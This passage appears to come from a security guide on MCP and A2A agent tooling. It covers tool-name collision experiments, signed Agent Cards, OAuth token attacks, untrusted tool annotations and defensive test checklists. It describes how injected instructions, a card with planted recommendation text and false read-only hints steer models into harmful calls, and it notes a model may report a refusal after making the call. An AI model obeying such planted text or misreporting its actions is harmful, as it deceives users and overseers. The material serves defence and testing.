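| Same name, copied description, matching inputs | 6 (94) | 100 | 84 (16) | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated name, copied description, matching inputs | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
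| Unrelated name, official-sounding description, matching inputs | 0 (22) | 50 | 42 (56) | 4 | 20 |

A shared name did little harm by itself. The input format mattered most. With the name and description both copied, changing only the inputs from unusable to matching raised the average from 0 to 78 percent. Rejecting duplicate names would not prevent the attack in the last row, where the names had nothing in common. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated that condition with five different unrelated names, DeepSeek V3 chose the attacker's tool in 70 percent of trials and GPT-5.4 in 25 percent.

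When the name, description and inputs all match, the model has almost nothing to choose by, and a blind guess would be right about half the time. Three models picked the attacker's tool 100 percent of the time, which suggests that something else tipped the choice, perhaps the order in which the client listed the tools. The study reports no test of that and covers only one task, so there is little reason to expect these exact rates elsewhere, but the models clearly had no reliable way to find the right provider.

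Claude Sonnet 5 mostly asked the user. Asking avoids a silent mistake, but it helps only if the host shows where each tool comes from and the user knows which provider is right.

Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool to a verified provider through signed tool lists, stable identifiers that include the provider, or fingerprints of the input formats, with the client enforcing the link. They did not test any of these methods. A host can start more simply by showing the model each tool under a combined name such as `payroll.get_payslip`. The prefix, here `payroll`, has to come from the host's own registry because `serverInfo` is unverified.

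Even with a combined name, the model still chooses which server to use. The operator can remove that choice by permitting `get_payslip` on the payroll server but not on the expenses server. Metere counts name collisions among the attacks that admission prevents, which is correct as long as the attacker's server is not admitted or the operator has not permitted the tool on it. If the operator permits the same tool on two servers, the model chooses again. MCP does not yet solve this problem. The Security Charter lists "Tool identity across servers" as open, with no named lead.

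### Signed cards for agents

Agents also hand tasks to other agents, often through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the protocol as an open standard for communication between independent, possibly opaque agent systems. Before sending a task, the client fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a JSON document that gives its name, description, skills, address and login requirements.

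According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the specification lets the publisher sign the card but doesn't require it, and recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present. In the agent framework AG2, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, as its *Card Signing* explains. Without signing and verification, someone who can replace the card can redirect calls to another host or remove a login requirement.

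The method for signing an Agent Card resembles Enclawed's. The signer puts the card into a standard form and signs it, and the signature names the key. According to an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation, the verifier fetches that key from a key set at an address that accompanies the signature. An attacker who substitutes a card can sign it with a new key and point to a key set under the attacker's control, and the signature will verify. The client therefore needs its own list of acceptable keys or key addresses, which serves the same purpose as Enclawed's trust root. An Agent Card also has no clearance field, so a valid signature does not establish what data the agent may receive.

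A signature doesn't make the card's claims true. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed the specification assuming that everyone follows it and turns on every optional safeguard. An agent could still advertise a skill it doesn't have, receive confidential data for the task and return invented results without breaking a rule, because only the publisher asserts the skills. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) adds that nothing inherently ties the card to the running program.

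Public Agent Cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people read every card and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analytics agent, and in the middle of its marketing text was a statement that the agent should be the top recommendation. A signature would have confirmed who wrote that statement but would not have shown that it was malicious.

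Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also tried language models as screeners. GPT-5.5, which agreed best with the human readers, caught 25 of the 28 bad cards and wrongly flagged 14 good ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the good cards, which would make it useless for automatic admission. The catch rates are rough because they rest on only 28 bad cards. A screener like this could help someone decide which cards to read first, but it can't replace a list of approved agents.

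### Checking that admission works

Run these tests with servers, keys and accounts set up for the purpose.

1. List every server in the host's registry, with its required level, its permitted tools and the person who approved it. Then ask the agent to use a server that is not on the list. The host should refuse, and a network monitor should show no tool call.
2. Serve a valid clearance document, then break one thing at a time: remove the signature, use an unknown or expired key, claim a level the key may not vouch for, raise the level after signing, claim too low a level, and serve the document from another host. Metere's proposal includes eleven such cases, two that a host must admit and nine that it must refuse.
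3. Confirm that a failed check blocks the connection. In Enclawed's log, `mcp.connect.warn` means that the host only gave a warning.
4. Find the servers that the host admits without a clearance document of their own. For each, record who signed the bridge and who chose the level.
5. Ask for a tool that the server offers but the list omits. Check the server's log as well as the agent's answer, since a model can report a refusal after the call has gone out. Check too whether the tool's definition reached the model.
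6. Connect two test servers that offer the same tool with the same inputs. Repeat the request in different wordings, swap the order of the servers, and see which one receives the calls. Then repeat the test with different names and similar descriptions.
7. Try to add a key to the trust root while the host is running, which should fail. Then time how long it takes to remove a key from every host, as if somebody had stolen it.
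8. If the agent uses A2A, give it an unsigned card and a card signed with an unknown key that points to its own key set. It should reject both.
9. Delete an entry from the middle of a copy of the log, and the last entry from another copy. The log's verifier should notice the first deletion. It will notice the second only if the latest fingerprint is also stored somewhere else.

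## Issuing access tokens that work at one server only

After the host admits the payroll server, the server still has to decide whether to answer Ana's agent. The request itself doesn't prove whose agent sent it, so the server relies on an access token. MCP takes most of its rules for these tokens from OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

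Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) divides the work among three parties. The client requests access on Ana's behalf, the authorization server logs her in and issues the token, and the MCP server checks the token before responding. The payroll provider can run its own authorization server or use a separate login service, which is at `login.example` in the examples below.

An agent may hold tokens for many servers, and it sends one with every request. If the token for the expenses server also worked at the payroll server, whoever runs the expenses server could use it to read Ana's salary.

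### Where the rules apply

Authorisation is optional in MCP. A web-based server that supports it SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. A local server SHOULD NOT follow them. The host starts a local server on the user's machine and communicates with it over stdio (standard input and output). The server takes credentials from its environment instead, for example an API key that the user has stored in the program's settings. No consent page or audience check protects such a key. Any program that can read the settings can use the key to do whatever the issuing service allows.

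Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. About 41 percent offered their tools without authentication, 30 percent used OAuth, and 29 percent used a fixed token or API key. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one, meant for a company's internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records.

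### From the first refusal to the first answer

The client begins by calling the payroll server without a token. The server refuses, and its refusal tells the client where to look next:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://payroll.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
                         scope="payslips:read"
```

A scope is a named permission, and this call needs `payslips:read`. The address leads to a document that lists the authorization servers the payroll server works with. The client picks one and fetches that server's description, which includes its issuer, the web address that identifies it. This issuer must be identical to the one the client looked up. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), the client must reject a document from `attacker.example` that lists `honest.example`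 as its issuer.

A malicious MCP server could also put addresses from the company's internal network in these documents, so that the client sends requests there on the attacker's behalf. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients require HTTPS and block private network addresses, including when a redirect leads to one.

The client then needs a client ID, which tells the authorization server which program is asking. With that, it opens Ana's browser at the authorization server (line breaks added, special characters left readable):

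```text
https://login.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://officeassistant.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=payslips:read
  &resource=https://payroll.example/mcp
  &code_challenge=(hash of a secret)
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=(random value)
```

After Ana logs in and approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the `redirect_uri` with an authorization code, a short string that the client can exchange for a token. Somebody might steal the code on the way, so the client has already made up a secret and sent the server only its hash, and it must present the secret itself to redeem the code. This is called PKCE, and a client must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it. The `state` value lets the client discard a response that belongs to another login.

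In the token request, the client sends the code, the secret and, again, the `resource` value. It gets back an access token and sometimes a refresh token, which it can later use to get new access tokens without asking Ana. It then puts the access token in the `Authorization` header of every request. It must never put the token in the web address, where server logs would record it.

Many authorization servers issue tokens as signed JSON. Ana's might contain:

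```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://payroll.example/mcp",
  "sub": "ana-4471",
  "scope": "payslips:read",
  "exp": 1796475600
}
```

Here `iss` is the issuer and `sub` is the user, so the payroll server can now look up the right payslip. The audience, `aud`, is the server the token is meant for. The payroll server checks the token's signature, expiry time, issuer and audience, and then whether its scope covers the tool. It answers an invalid or expired token with status 401. If the token is valid but lacks a required scope, the server should answer with 403 and list the scopes the call needs.

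### What each rule prevents

The rules marked MUST bind only those who implement authorisation in the first place.

| Rule | Strength | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Client names the intended server in `resource`, in both requests | MUST | The authorization server can't tell which server the token is for |
| MCP server rejects tokens meant for other servers | MUST | One server reuses a user's token at another |
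| Client checks the issuer in the authorization server's description | MUST | An attacker's description passes for an honest one |
| Authorization server includes `iss` when it returns a code | SHOULD | The client can't tell who issued the code |
| Client compares `iss`, if present, with the issuer it expects | MUST | The client sends the code to the wrong authorization server |
| Client ties its registered credentials to their issuer | MUST | The client presents one authorization server's credentials to another |
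| Client uses PKCE | MUST | A thief redeems a stolen code |
| Authorization server keeps access tokens short-lived | SHOULD | A leaked token works for a long time |

The first two rules together restrict a token to one server, and this restriction depends mostly on the second. A client must send `resource` even if the authorization server ignores it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the value ties the token to its audience only if the authorization server supports this. If the authorization server doesn't, the MCP server must confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token. I expect some developers to switch the check off instead, because everything then appears to work.

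How often servers skip the audience check is unknown. Zhou and colleagues looked for nine types of flaw in OAuth servers, none of which concerns the audience.

The `iss` rule, new in July, stops mix-up attacks. Suppose Ana's agent also connects to a puzzle site run by an attacker who has an authorization server. When the client starts a login there, the attacker redirects Ana's browser to `login.example`. Ana recognises the page and approves, and `login.example` returns a code. Without `iss`, the client treats the code as coming from the puzzle site and sends it there, along with the PKCE secret. If the response includes `iss`, the client detects that it names `login.example` instead of the attacker's server, and stops before sending anything.

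If `iss` is missing, the client rejects the response only when the expected authorization server has advertised support for `iss`. An attacker's server won't advertise it, so users of `login.example` are protected only if `login.example` sends `iss`. Sending it is still only recommended, but a later version of Model Context Protocol is expected to make it mandatory.

Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), a post by a network security company, explains why MCP is more exposed to this than most uses of OAuth. OAuth developed in settings where many applications used one login service. An MCP client deals with many authorization servers, some of which it has only just discovered. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) points out that the remedies are old, since none of the July changes introduces a new OAuth concept.

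### A proxy that acts for the wrong client

Many MCP servers pass requests on to another company's service, as did 81 of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth. Such a proxy can become a confused deputy, a program that someone manipulates into using its legitimate authority for them. Model Context Protocol describes a case that needs four conditions: the outside service identifies the proxy by one fixed client ID, the proxy lets new clients register themselves, the outside service stores a user's consent in a browser cookie, and the proxy doesn't require the user's consent for each client.

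With a cloud storage service behind the proxy, the attack runs like this:

1. Ana connects her agent through the proxy and approves access on the storage service's page. The service leaves a cookie in her browser.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives an address of the attacker's own as the place to send codes.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a login for this client, and she clicks it.
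4. The storage service sees the proxy's usual client ID and the cookie, and skips its consent page.
5. The proxy receives the storage service's code, issues a code of its own for the new client, and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and reaches Ana's files through the proxy.

Ana approved the proxy but not this client. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

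The proxy must keep its own record of which clients each user has approved and check it before forwarding a user to the storage service. For a new client, it must show a consent page with the client's name, the permissions and the address that will receive the code. It must set the cookie that tracks the login only after the user approves, because otherwise a crafted link could bypass the consent page.

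### Why a server must not pass a token on

A proxy could avoid the second login by forwarding Ana's token to the storage service. MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. It works only if either the proxy or the storage service accepts a token meant for the other. If the storage service accepts tokens meant for other servers, any server that holds such a token can use it there too. The requests may also appear under the wrong program in the storage service's logs, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

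The proxy must instead act as an OAuth client of the storage service and get a separate token. Ana's client can't see this second token, so it still has to trust the proxy to request only the access it needs and to store the token safely.

### Identifying the client by a web address

A client often connects to a server whose operator doesn't know the client exists. MCP's earlier solution was dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its name and redirect address to the authorization server and receives a client ID. Anyone can submit any details, including the name of a well-known program.

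Open registration is also a nuisance to run. Parecki (2025), who co-wrote its replacement, says clients have no standard way to check whether a registration is still valid, so many register again at every login and the records pile up. The security risk of an open registration endpoint also discouraged companies from using MCP.

Zhou and colleagues found flaws in dynamic registration on 96.6 percent of their 119 servers, and at least one flaw of some kind on every server. Those rates probably overstate the problem for MCP as a whole, because the researchers tested only servers that offered dynamic registration and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls. Even so, 325 confirmed flaws in 119 working services is a poor record.

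Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) now prefers Client ID Metadata Documents. The client ID is itself a web address, at which the client's publisher places a short file:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://officeassistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "OfficeAssistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file, checks that `client_id` matches the file's address exactly, and accepts only the redirect addresses listed in the file. An impostor can copy the name into a file on another site but can't add a redirect address to the original file. The authorization server therefore trusts whoever controls `officeassistant.example`, and it can restrict access to domains it knows. Because it fetches files from addresses that strangers supply, it needs the same protection as the client against being made to fetch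 from internal addresses.

The method is weaker for programs on the user's own machine. The redirect address `127.0.0.1` means "this computer", so another program on Ana's laptop could present OfficeAssistant's client ID and wait for the code there. The authorization server must show the redirect hostname and should warn about local addresses, but Ana would see the same hostname and warning for the genuine program.

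Dynamic registration still works, and MCP's deprecation policy keeps it for at least twelve months from July. The standard behind its replacement is unfinished, and Parecki and Smith (2026) published another working draft of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* on 6 July.

### When the employer decides

Ana's company may not want each employee to decide what to approve on consent pages. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves that decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles employees' logins.

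Ana signs in to the client with her work account. The client asks the identity provider for permission to use the payroll server, and the identity provider checks the request against the company's policy, using information such as which groups Ana belongs to. If the policy allows it, the client receives an ID-JAG, a signed statement addressed to the payroll provider's authorization server. The authorization server checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time, then issues its own access token. Ana sees no consent page for the payroll server.

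The payroll provider now relies on the identity provider for both Ana's identity and the company's approval, so one wrong group setting can open the server to a whole department. Revoking access at the identity provider takes effect immediately, as the extension's documentation says, but only for new tokens. An access token the client already holds keeps working until it expires, unless the payroll provider can cancel it, so short lifetimes matter here too.

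According to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), the extension became stable in June 2026, with Okta as the first identity provider and Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients. It is off by default, and the identity provider, client and authorization server must all support it. Atlassian offers it in a private beta but still issues its own tokens with its own scopes after checking the company's statement.

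### Tokens that need a key

MCP's access tokens are bearer tokens, so anybody who holds one can use it. If Ana's token ends up in a log, anyone who reads the log can fetch her payslips until the token expires. The audience check makes a stolen token useless at other servers but doesn't stop a thief from using it at the server it was issued for.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449, 2023) defines a defence against the use of stolen tokens. The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client sends a proof signed with the private key, which covers the request's method and address, the time and a hash of the token. A thief with only the token can't produce this proof. The proof doesn't cover the request's body, so it can't replace encryption of the connection or a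 signature over the whole message.

Mutual TLS gets a similar result at a lower level. The client presents a certificate when it opens the connection, and the token works only with that certificate. This is harder to arrange when a gateway ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the server.

Neither method is in MCP's core authorisation rules, which describe only bearer tokens, or in its official authorisation extensions. MCP's roadmap, updated on 16 November 2026, lists finishing the DPoP specification as work for a group that is still forming. The next MCP release is due on 30 March 2027, but the roadmap contains no commitment to include DPoP in it. A company that controls both the client and the server can use either method now, but it can't expect other people's clients to support it.

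### What a valid token can't show

None of these checks distinguishes a call Ana asked for from one caused by injected text. If she has approved `bank:write` and a hidden instruction leads the model to call `change_bank_account`, the token's issuer, audience and scope are all still correct. A key-bound token would also pass, because the host would sign the proof.

Tigera adds that the token identifies the host application, so two hundred agents behind one host look like a single client. A scope also can't express a rule such as "only amounts below X". Tigera sells a product that enforces such rules, but the limitation is clear from the protocol.

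Narrow scopes reduce the damage. The payroll server can request only `payslips:read` at first and return a 403 when a call needs `bank:write`, which sends the client back to the authorization server for more permission. Ana then has a chance to notice a change she didn't ask for. But Model Context Protocol has the client request its earlier scopes along with the new one, to avoid losing permissions. After Ana first changes her account herself, the token includes `bank:write`, and the next call needs no approval. The host could discard the broader token after use. The server should also name a scope in its first refusal, because otherwise the client requests every scope in the server's published list.

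These rules work poorly for agents that run without a user present, because MCP is designed for a person who can consent in a browser. According to the roadmap, many of these agents rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The roadmap includes plans for a standard way for agents to identify themselves, which would let the payroll server identify the agent that made the call.

### Negative tests

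Run these on your own servers, with test accounts.

1. Call a protected tool with no token, then with an expired one. Both calls should get 401. A valid token without the right scope should get 403, and the tool should not run.
2. Present a valid token that the same authorization server issued for another MCP server. The server should refuse it. A token from a different issuer proves little here, because the server may reject it for its signature and never check the audience.
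3. Give the client an authorization server description with the wrong issuer. It should stop before it opens the browser.
4. Return a code with the wrong `iss`, and then one with no `iss` from an authorization server that advertises it. In neither case should the code reach any token endpoint.
5. Switch the MCP server to a new authorization server. A client with registered credentials should register again or report an error, and never send the old credentials.
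6. Remove PKCE support from the authorization server's description, which should make the client refuse. Then test the authorization server: omit the code challenge, redeem a code twice, and change one character of the redirect address. It should reject each attempt.
7. Approve one client at a proxy, then start a login for a second client in the same browser. The proxy should show a consent page that names the second client.
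8. Compare fingerprints of the token a proxy receives and the token it sends on. They should differ.
9. For each local server, list the credentials in its environment and what each one permits. Try an action that the server shouldn't need. If it succeeds, replace the key with a narrower one.
10. Put an instruction to call a harmless test tool in a document, and ask the agent to summarise the document. If the call goes out, the server will accept the token, so any protection has to come from the host.

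## Using a server's own statements about its tools

A valid token doesn't show whether Ana wanted a call, so the host has to decide which calls need her approval. If it asks about every call, she will soon approve them without reading, but if it never asks, one injected instruction can get her files deleted. To ask about only the risky calls, the host has to know what each tool does, and often its only source is the server's own description.

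A server can make statements about a tool in its annotations, an optional part of the tool definition. Since March 2025, annotations have consisted of a display title and four true-or-false hints. The meanings and defaults below come from the July 2026 schema published with the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | What a client can decide with it |
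|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | Whether to skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things (if false, it only adds) | true | Whether to show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true | Whether to check the output for untrusted content |

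The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only, because a read-only tool makes no changes that could be destructive or repeated.

Each hint defaults to its cautious value, so a client that follows the defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that writes, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with external entities. Hints can therefore only relax such a client's checks. Setting `destructiveHint` to true, for example, matches what the client already assumes.

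Two of the hints cover less than their names suggest. A tool that only adds things counts as non-destructive, yet it can still do harm. Sending an email destroys nothing, but Ana can't take it back. The open-world hint depends on what the server's developer counts as external, which can mean outside the company network or outside the machine, according to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post on annotations. A developer might call Ana's mailbox a closed domain even though any stranger can write to it.

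### A delete tool with and without hints

Suppose Ana asks her agent to clear old drafts out of a team folder, and the file server offers a tool named `delete_file`.

If the tool has no annotations, the client uses the defaults. It shows Ana which files the call would delete and waits for her answer. If the connection drops before the server replies, the client doesn't repeat the call on its own.

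An honest server would add this to the tool definition:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

Ana still gets the prompt because the tool is destructive. If the client trusts the server, it may now retry after a dropped connection. Developers disagree about whether a deletion tool should be marked idempotent. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) treats deletion as idempotent. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) sets the hint to false for a tool that deletes users, on the grounds that deleting twice differs from deleting once. Trofimov and Novikov's reading fits the schema better, since a second deletion normally changes nothing. But if a colleague saves a new file under the old name between the two calls, the retry will delete the new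 file.

A dishonest server would set `readOnlyHint` to true. A client that believes the hint skips the prompt, and Ana finds out later that her files are gone. A client that doesn't trust the server ignores the hint and asks her, just as it would if the tool had no annotations. If the server runs on Ana's machine, the operating system can also deny it write access to the folder. If a remote server stores the files itself, the host can only withhold the call. (The server's operator could delete the files without any call, so the decision to use that server at all matters more than the prompt.)

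Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses hints both to loosen and to tighten its approval checks. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks before calling a tool that the server marks as destructive, even if the server also marks it as read-only. This is stricter than the schema, under which the destructive hint has no meaning for a read-only tool.

Codex also has a "writes" mode, which runs tools marked read-only without a prompt and doesn't verify the mark. *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this mode and recommends combining it with a list of approved servers, a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can touch) and Codex's automated reviewer. However, OpenAI says the reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise pause for a person. A call to a tool marked read-only wouldn't pause, so the reviewer wouldn't catch a false mark.

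### The dispute over untrusted hints

While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, said that annotations would be valuable if clients could trust them, but asked what a client could do with a flag it can't rely on. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title.

As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint, and clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them based on the information it has about the server.

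In practice this is close to Hosmer's position. The defaults already assume the worst case, so a client that ignores a hint behaves like one that reads it but refuses to rely on it. The C# kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, says clients should never base tool use decisions on annotations from untrusted servers.

Spahr-Summers's question then becomes how a client should decide whether to trust a server. According to the March post, most clients trust a server if it has been installed. Installation is weak evidence that a server is trustworthy, because people install servers for what they offer and seldom examine their code.

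Hosmer was also right to include the title. A false title can do harm if the host shows it in its approval prompt, though the March post treats it as harmless. For example, Ana could approve a call to a delete tool titled "Refresh folder" that she would otherwise have refused. The prompt should also show the tool's real name and the arguments.

### What hints can and can't do

By March 2026 the maintainers had a year of experience with annotations, but most of the uses they described were still rare. Clients commonly used annotations only to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. A company could also let annotations from its internal servers determine policy and treat those from unknown servers as informational, but few clients made that distinction. No client let users filter tools by their annotations or showed the annotations in approval prompts. The closest feature in production was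 GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users had turned on.

Hints can also feed a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call. One such rule is "no destructive tools without approval". The hints don't have to be perfectly reliable if the engine checks them against other information.

The post also describes the limits of hints. A hint is a fixed statement about a tool, so it doesn't stop the model from following an instruction hidden in a calendar entry. It also describes only one tool, while the risk often comes from the combination of tools in a session.

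The maintainers suggested five questions for judging any new annotation. Here they are applied to a possible hint that a tool reads private data:

1. What would a client do differently? It could ask Ana before any later call that sends data out. Maintainer Jonathan Hefner had objected to an early draft of one proposal because it was unclear "how a client would behave differently when presented with these annotations".
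2. Does the hint need trust to be useful? A client can act on "yes" from any server, because a false "yes" costs only some extra prompts. It can act on "no" only if it trusts the server.
3. Could `_meta` carry it instead? Yes, if one company runs both the client and the server. Other clients would ignore a key they didn't recognise.
4. Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools? Yes, and this is the main reason to have it.
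5. Is it a hint or a contract? It's a hint, so it can't guarantee that private data stays inside the company.

The second question is hardest to answer for the existing read-only hint. Its main use is to skip a prompt, which is safe only if the hint is true.

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March, but the July schema has the same four hints. An interest group is studying the proposals, though Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* allows it only to make recommendations.

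### How many tools have hints

Three studies from 2026 counted annotations, and their results differ widely.

Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July. They sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 servers with a remote address, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. They recorded the hints for all 98,291 tools but did not call the tools.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested servers that run on the user's machine. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active registry entries that developers had published through npm, a package service for JavaScript, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools in total. Afsar had earlier run the same test on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers.

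For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub, ranked the results by stars and screened them by hand until they had 100 server projects, with 1,856 tools.

| Sample | Tools | Tools without annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov: remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
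| Afsar: random local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Afsar: hand-picked servers | 200 | 41.5% |
| Shi and colleagues: popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |

One publisher, pipeworx-io, accounts for the gap between the first two rows. It runs 1,274 of the servers that answered and supplies 45 percent of the tools, every one of which has all four hints set. Because the census counts tools, this publisher's template has almost as much weight as all other publishers' choices combined. The 47.2 percent figure is more useful for someone connecting to servers from other publishers.

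The choice of servers also affects how common annotations appear to be. They were more common in Afsar's hand-picked sample than in the random one because reference servers tend to have them. They were least common in the popular projects that Shi and colleagues studied, although the same reasoning would predict a high rate there. Shi and colleagues may have collected their data earlier, when fewer servers had hints. They also left out projects that generate tool definitions while running, which may have lowered their figure. There is no evidence yet for either explanation. Even their figure may be too high, because a tool with only a title in its annotations would count as annotated.

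In Afsar's random sample, every server annotated either all of its tools or none, which suggests that developers usually make the choice once for the whole server.

A server can also set a hint that gives the client no information. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8 percent of tools, but it applied to only 12.9 percent, because the others were marked read-only. Servers marked only 3.1 percent of tools as destructive. Excluding the largest publisher hardly changes the last two figures.

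A server may set a hint that doesn't apply to a tool in order to stay compatible with clients. Glama's *Set destructiveHint in tool annotations* reproduces a change note for a server that turns database-style queries into tools. The developer had relied on the rule that clients ignore the destructive hint on read-only tools, but OpenAI's client didn't appear to follow it, so the server started marking its read-only tools as non-destructive too.

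Many tools may be able to destroy data despite the 3.1 percent figure. A quarter had no annotations, and a careful client has to treat each of those as potentially destructive. None of the three studies checked whether the hints were true.

### Security guidance in the description

A server can also put warnings in a tool's description, which the model reads. Shi and colleagues found security guidance in only 7 percent of descriptions and tested whether adding it would help.

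The paper focuses on honest servers with a bug that lets an argument, such as a web address or a file path, reach a sensitive operation without being properly checked. An attacker who gets the model to supply a harmful argument can then make the server run commands or open files that it shouldn't. Of the 53 reported MCP server vulnerabilities collected for the paper, 43 were of this kind. Repairs changed about 204 lines of code on average, so a fix that needs only text is attractive.

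The SpellSmith system first uses a tool's name, description and input format to estimate which arguments could be dangerous. It then adds a warning to the description that lists the risks and the kinds of request the model should refuse. Before each call, it prompts the model to reconsider the user's intent and the proposed arguments.

Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts aimed at 130 tools. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded at least once.

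| Warning in the description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89 | 3.16 |
| General warning about this kind of bug | 28.41 | 1.52 |
| Warning about the wrong vulnerability | 12.75 | 0.51 |
| Warning about the risk SpellSmith identified | 9.09 | 0.13 |

The full system let through one prompt out of 792. Most of the improvement came from asking the model to reconsider, which cut the share of prompts let through from 63.89 to 3.16 percent without any warning in the description.

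Shi and colleagues say the guidance is more precise because SpellSmith identifies the specific risk. But in the third row, a warning about the wrong vulnerability worked much better than a general warning and nearly as well as one about the right vulnerability. Precision may therefore matter less than they think, and a detailed warning may just make the model more cautious overall.

That caution could also lead the model to refuse legitimate calls. The results wouldn't show this because they cover only attacks, so a model that refused every call would have scored perfectly. The reported results are also limited to GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

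The warnings also don't fix the bug in the server, so anyone who can call the server without going through the model can still exploit it. The experiment assumes the server is trustworthy. A malicious server can use the same description field for tool poisoning, so a host that wants such warnings should write them itself or review the server's text first.

### Whether more hints would help

MCP users fall into two groups, according to the March post. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes. Companies want more annotations than MCP has now.

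A policy engine can enforce a rule such as "block tools that reach outsiders once the session has read private data" only if it can identify which tools read private data, and no current hint covers this. Vaughan points out that a tool can be read-only and closed-world and still read passwords from a local file. Employees of GitHub and OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, after running into such gaps in their own products.

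Any additional hints would still have to come from a source the client can trust. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* suggests that a registry could check the hints against the source code before listing a server. A policy engine could then treat them as verified. This seems workable for a server that the user installs in a fixed version, but it is weaker for a remote server because the operator can change the code after the check.

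A sandbox works whether the hints are true or false, which is a strong reason to rely on it. It can stop a local program from reaching the network, but it can't control what a remote server does with data it has received. If the sandbox allows connections to the payroll server, it probably can't distinguish a request for a payslip from a request to change a bank account.

Trofimov and Novikov raise a different objection, that some problems need more than a true-or-false hint. Suppose the agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the server answers. If `idempotentHint` is false, the client shouldn't retry, but it still can't tell whether the payment went through. It needs a way to ask the server, or an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. A server can offer either through its own tools and arguments, but the client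 then has to learn how each server does it.

A larger vocabulary of hints would help most where someone has already vetted the servers, because hints from unvetted servers would mostly add claims for the client to ignore. A company that runs both the client and the servers can start now with its own `_meta` keys and find out which ones its policy engine uses.

### When a hint may relax a check

These rules apply to hints that would let the host skip a prompt, retry a call or trust a result more, but not to hints that would make it more careful.

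1. Treat a missing hint as the cautious default. To test this, connect a server whose tools have no annotations. The host should ask before each call and never retry on its own.
2. Accept a relaxing hint only from a server that a named person has vetted. Installation alone isn't enough, and neither is a valid certificate or access token.
3. Check the hint itself. Read the code if it's available, or call the tool with a test account and compare the data before and after. A test can expose a false read-only hint but can't prove that one is true, because the tool may behave differently later.
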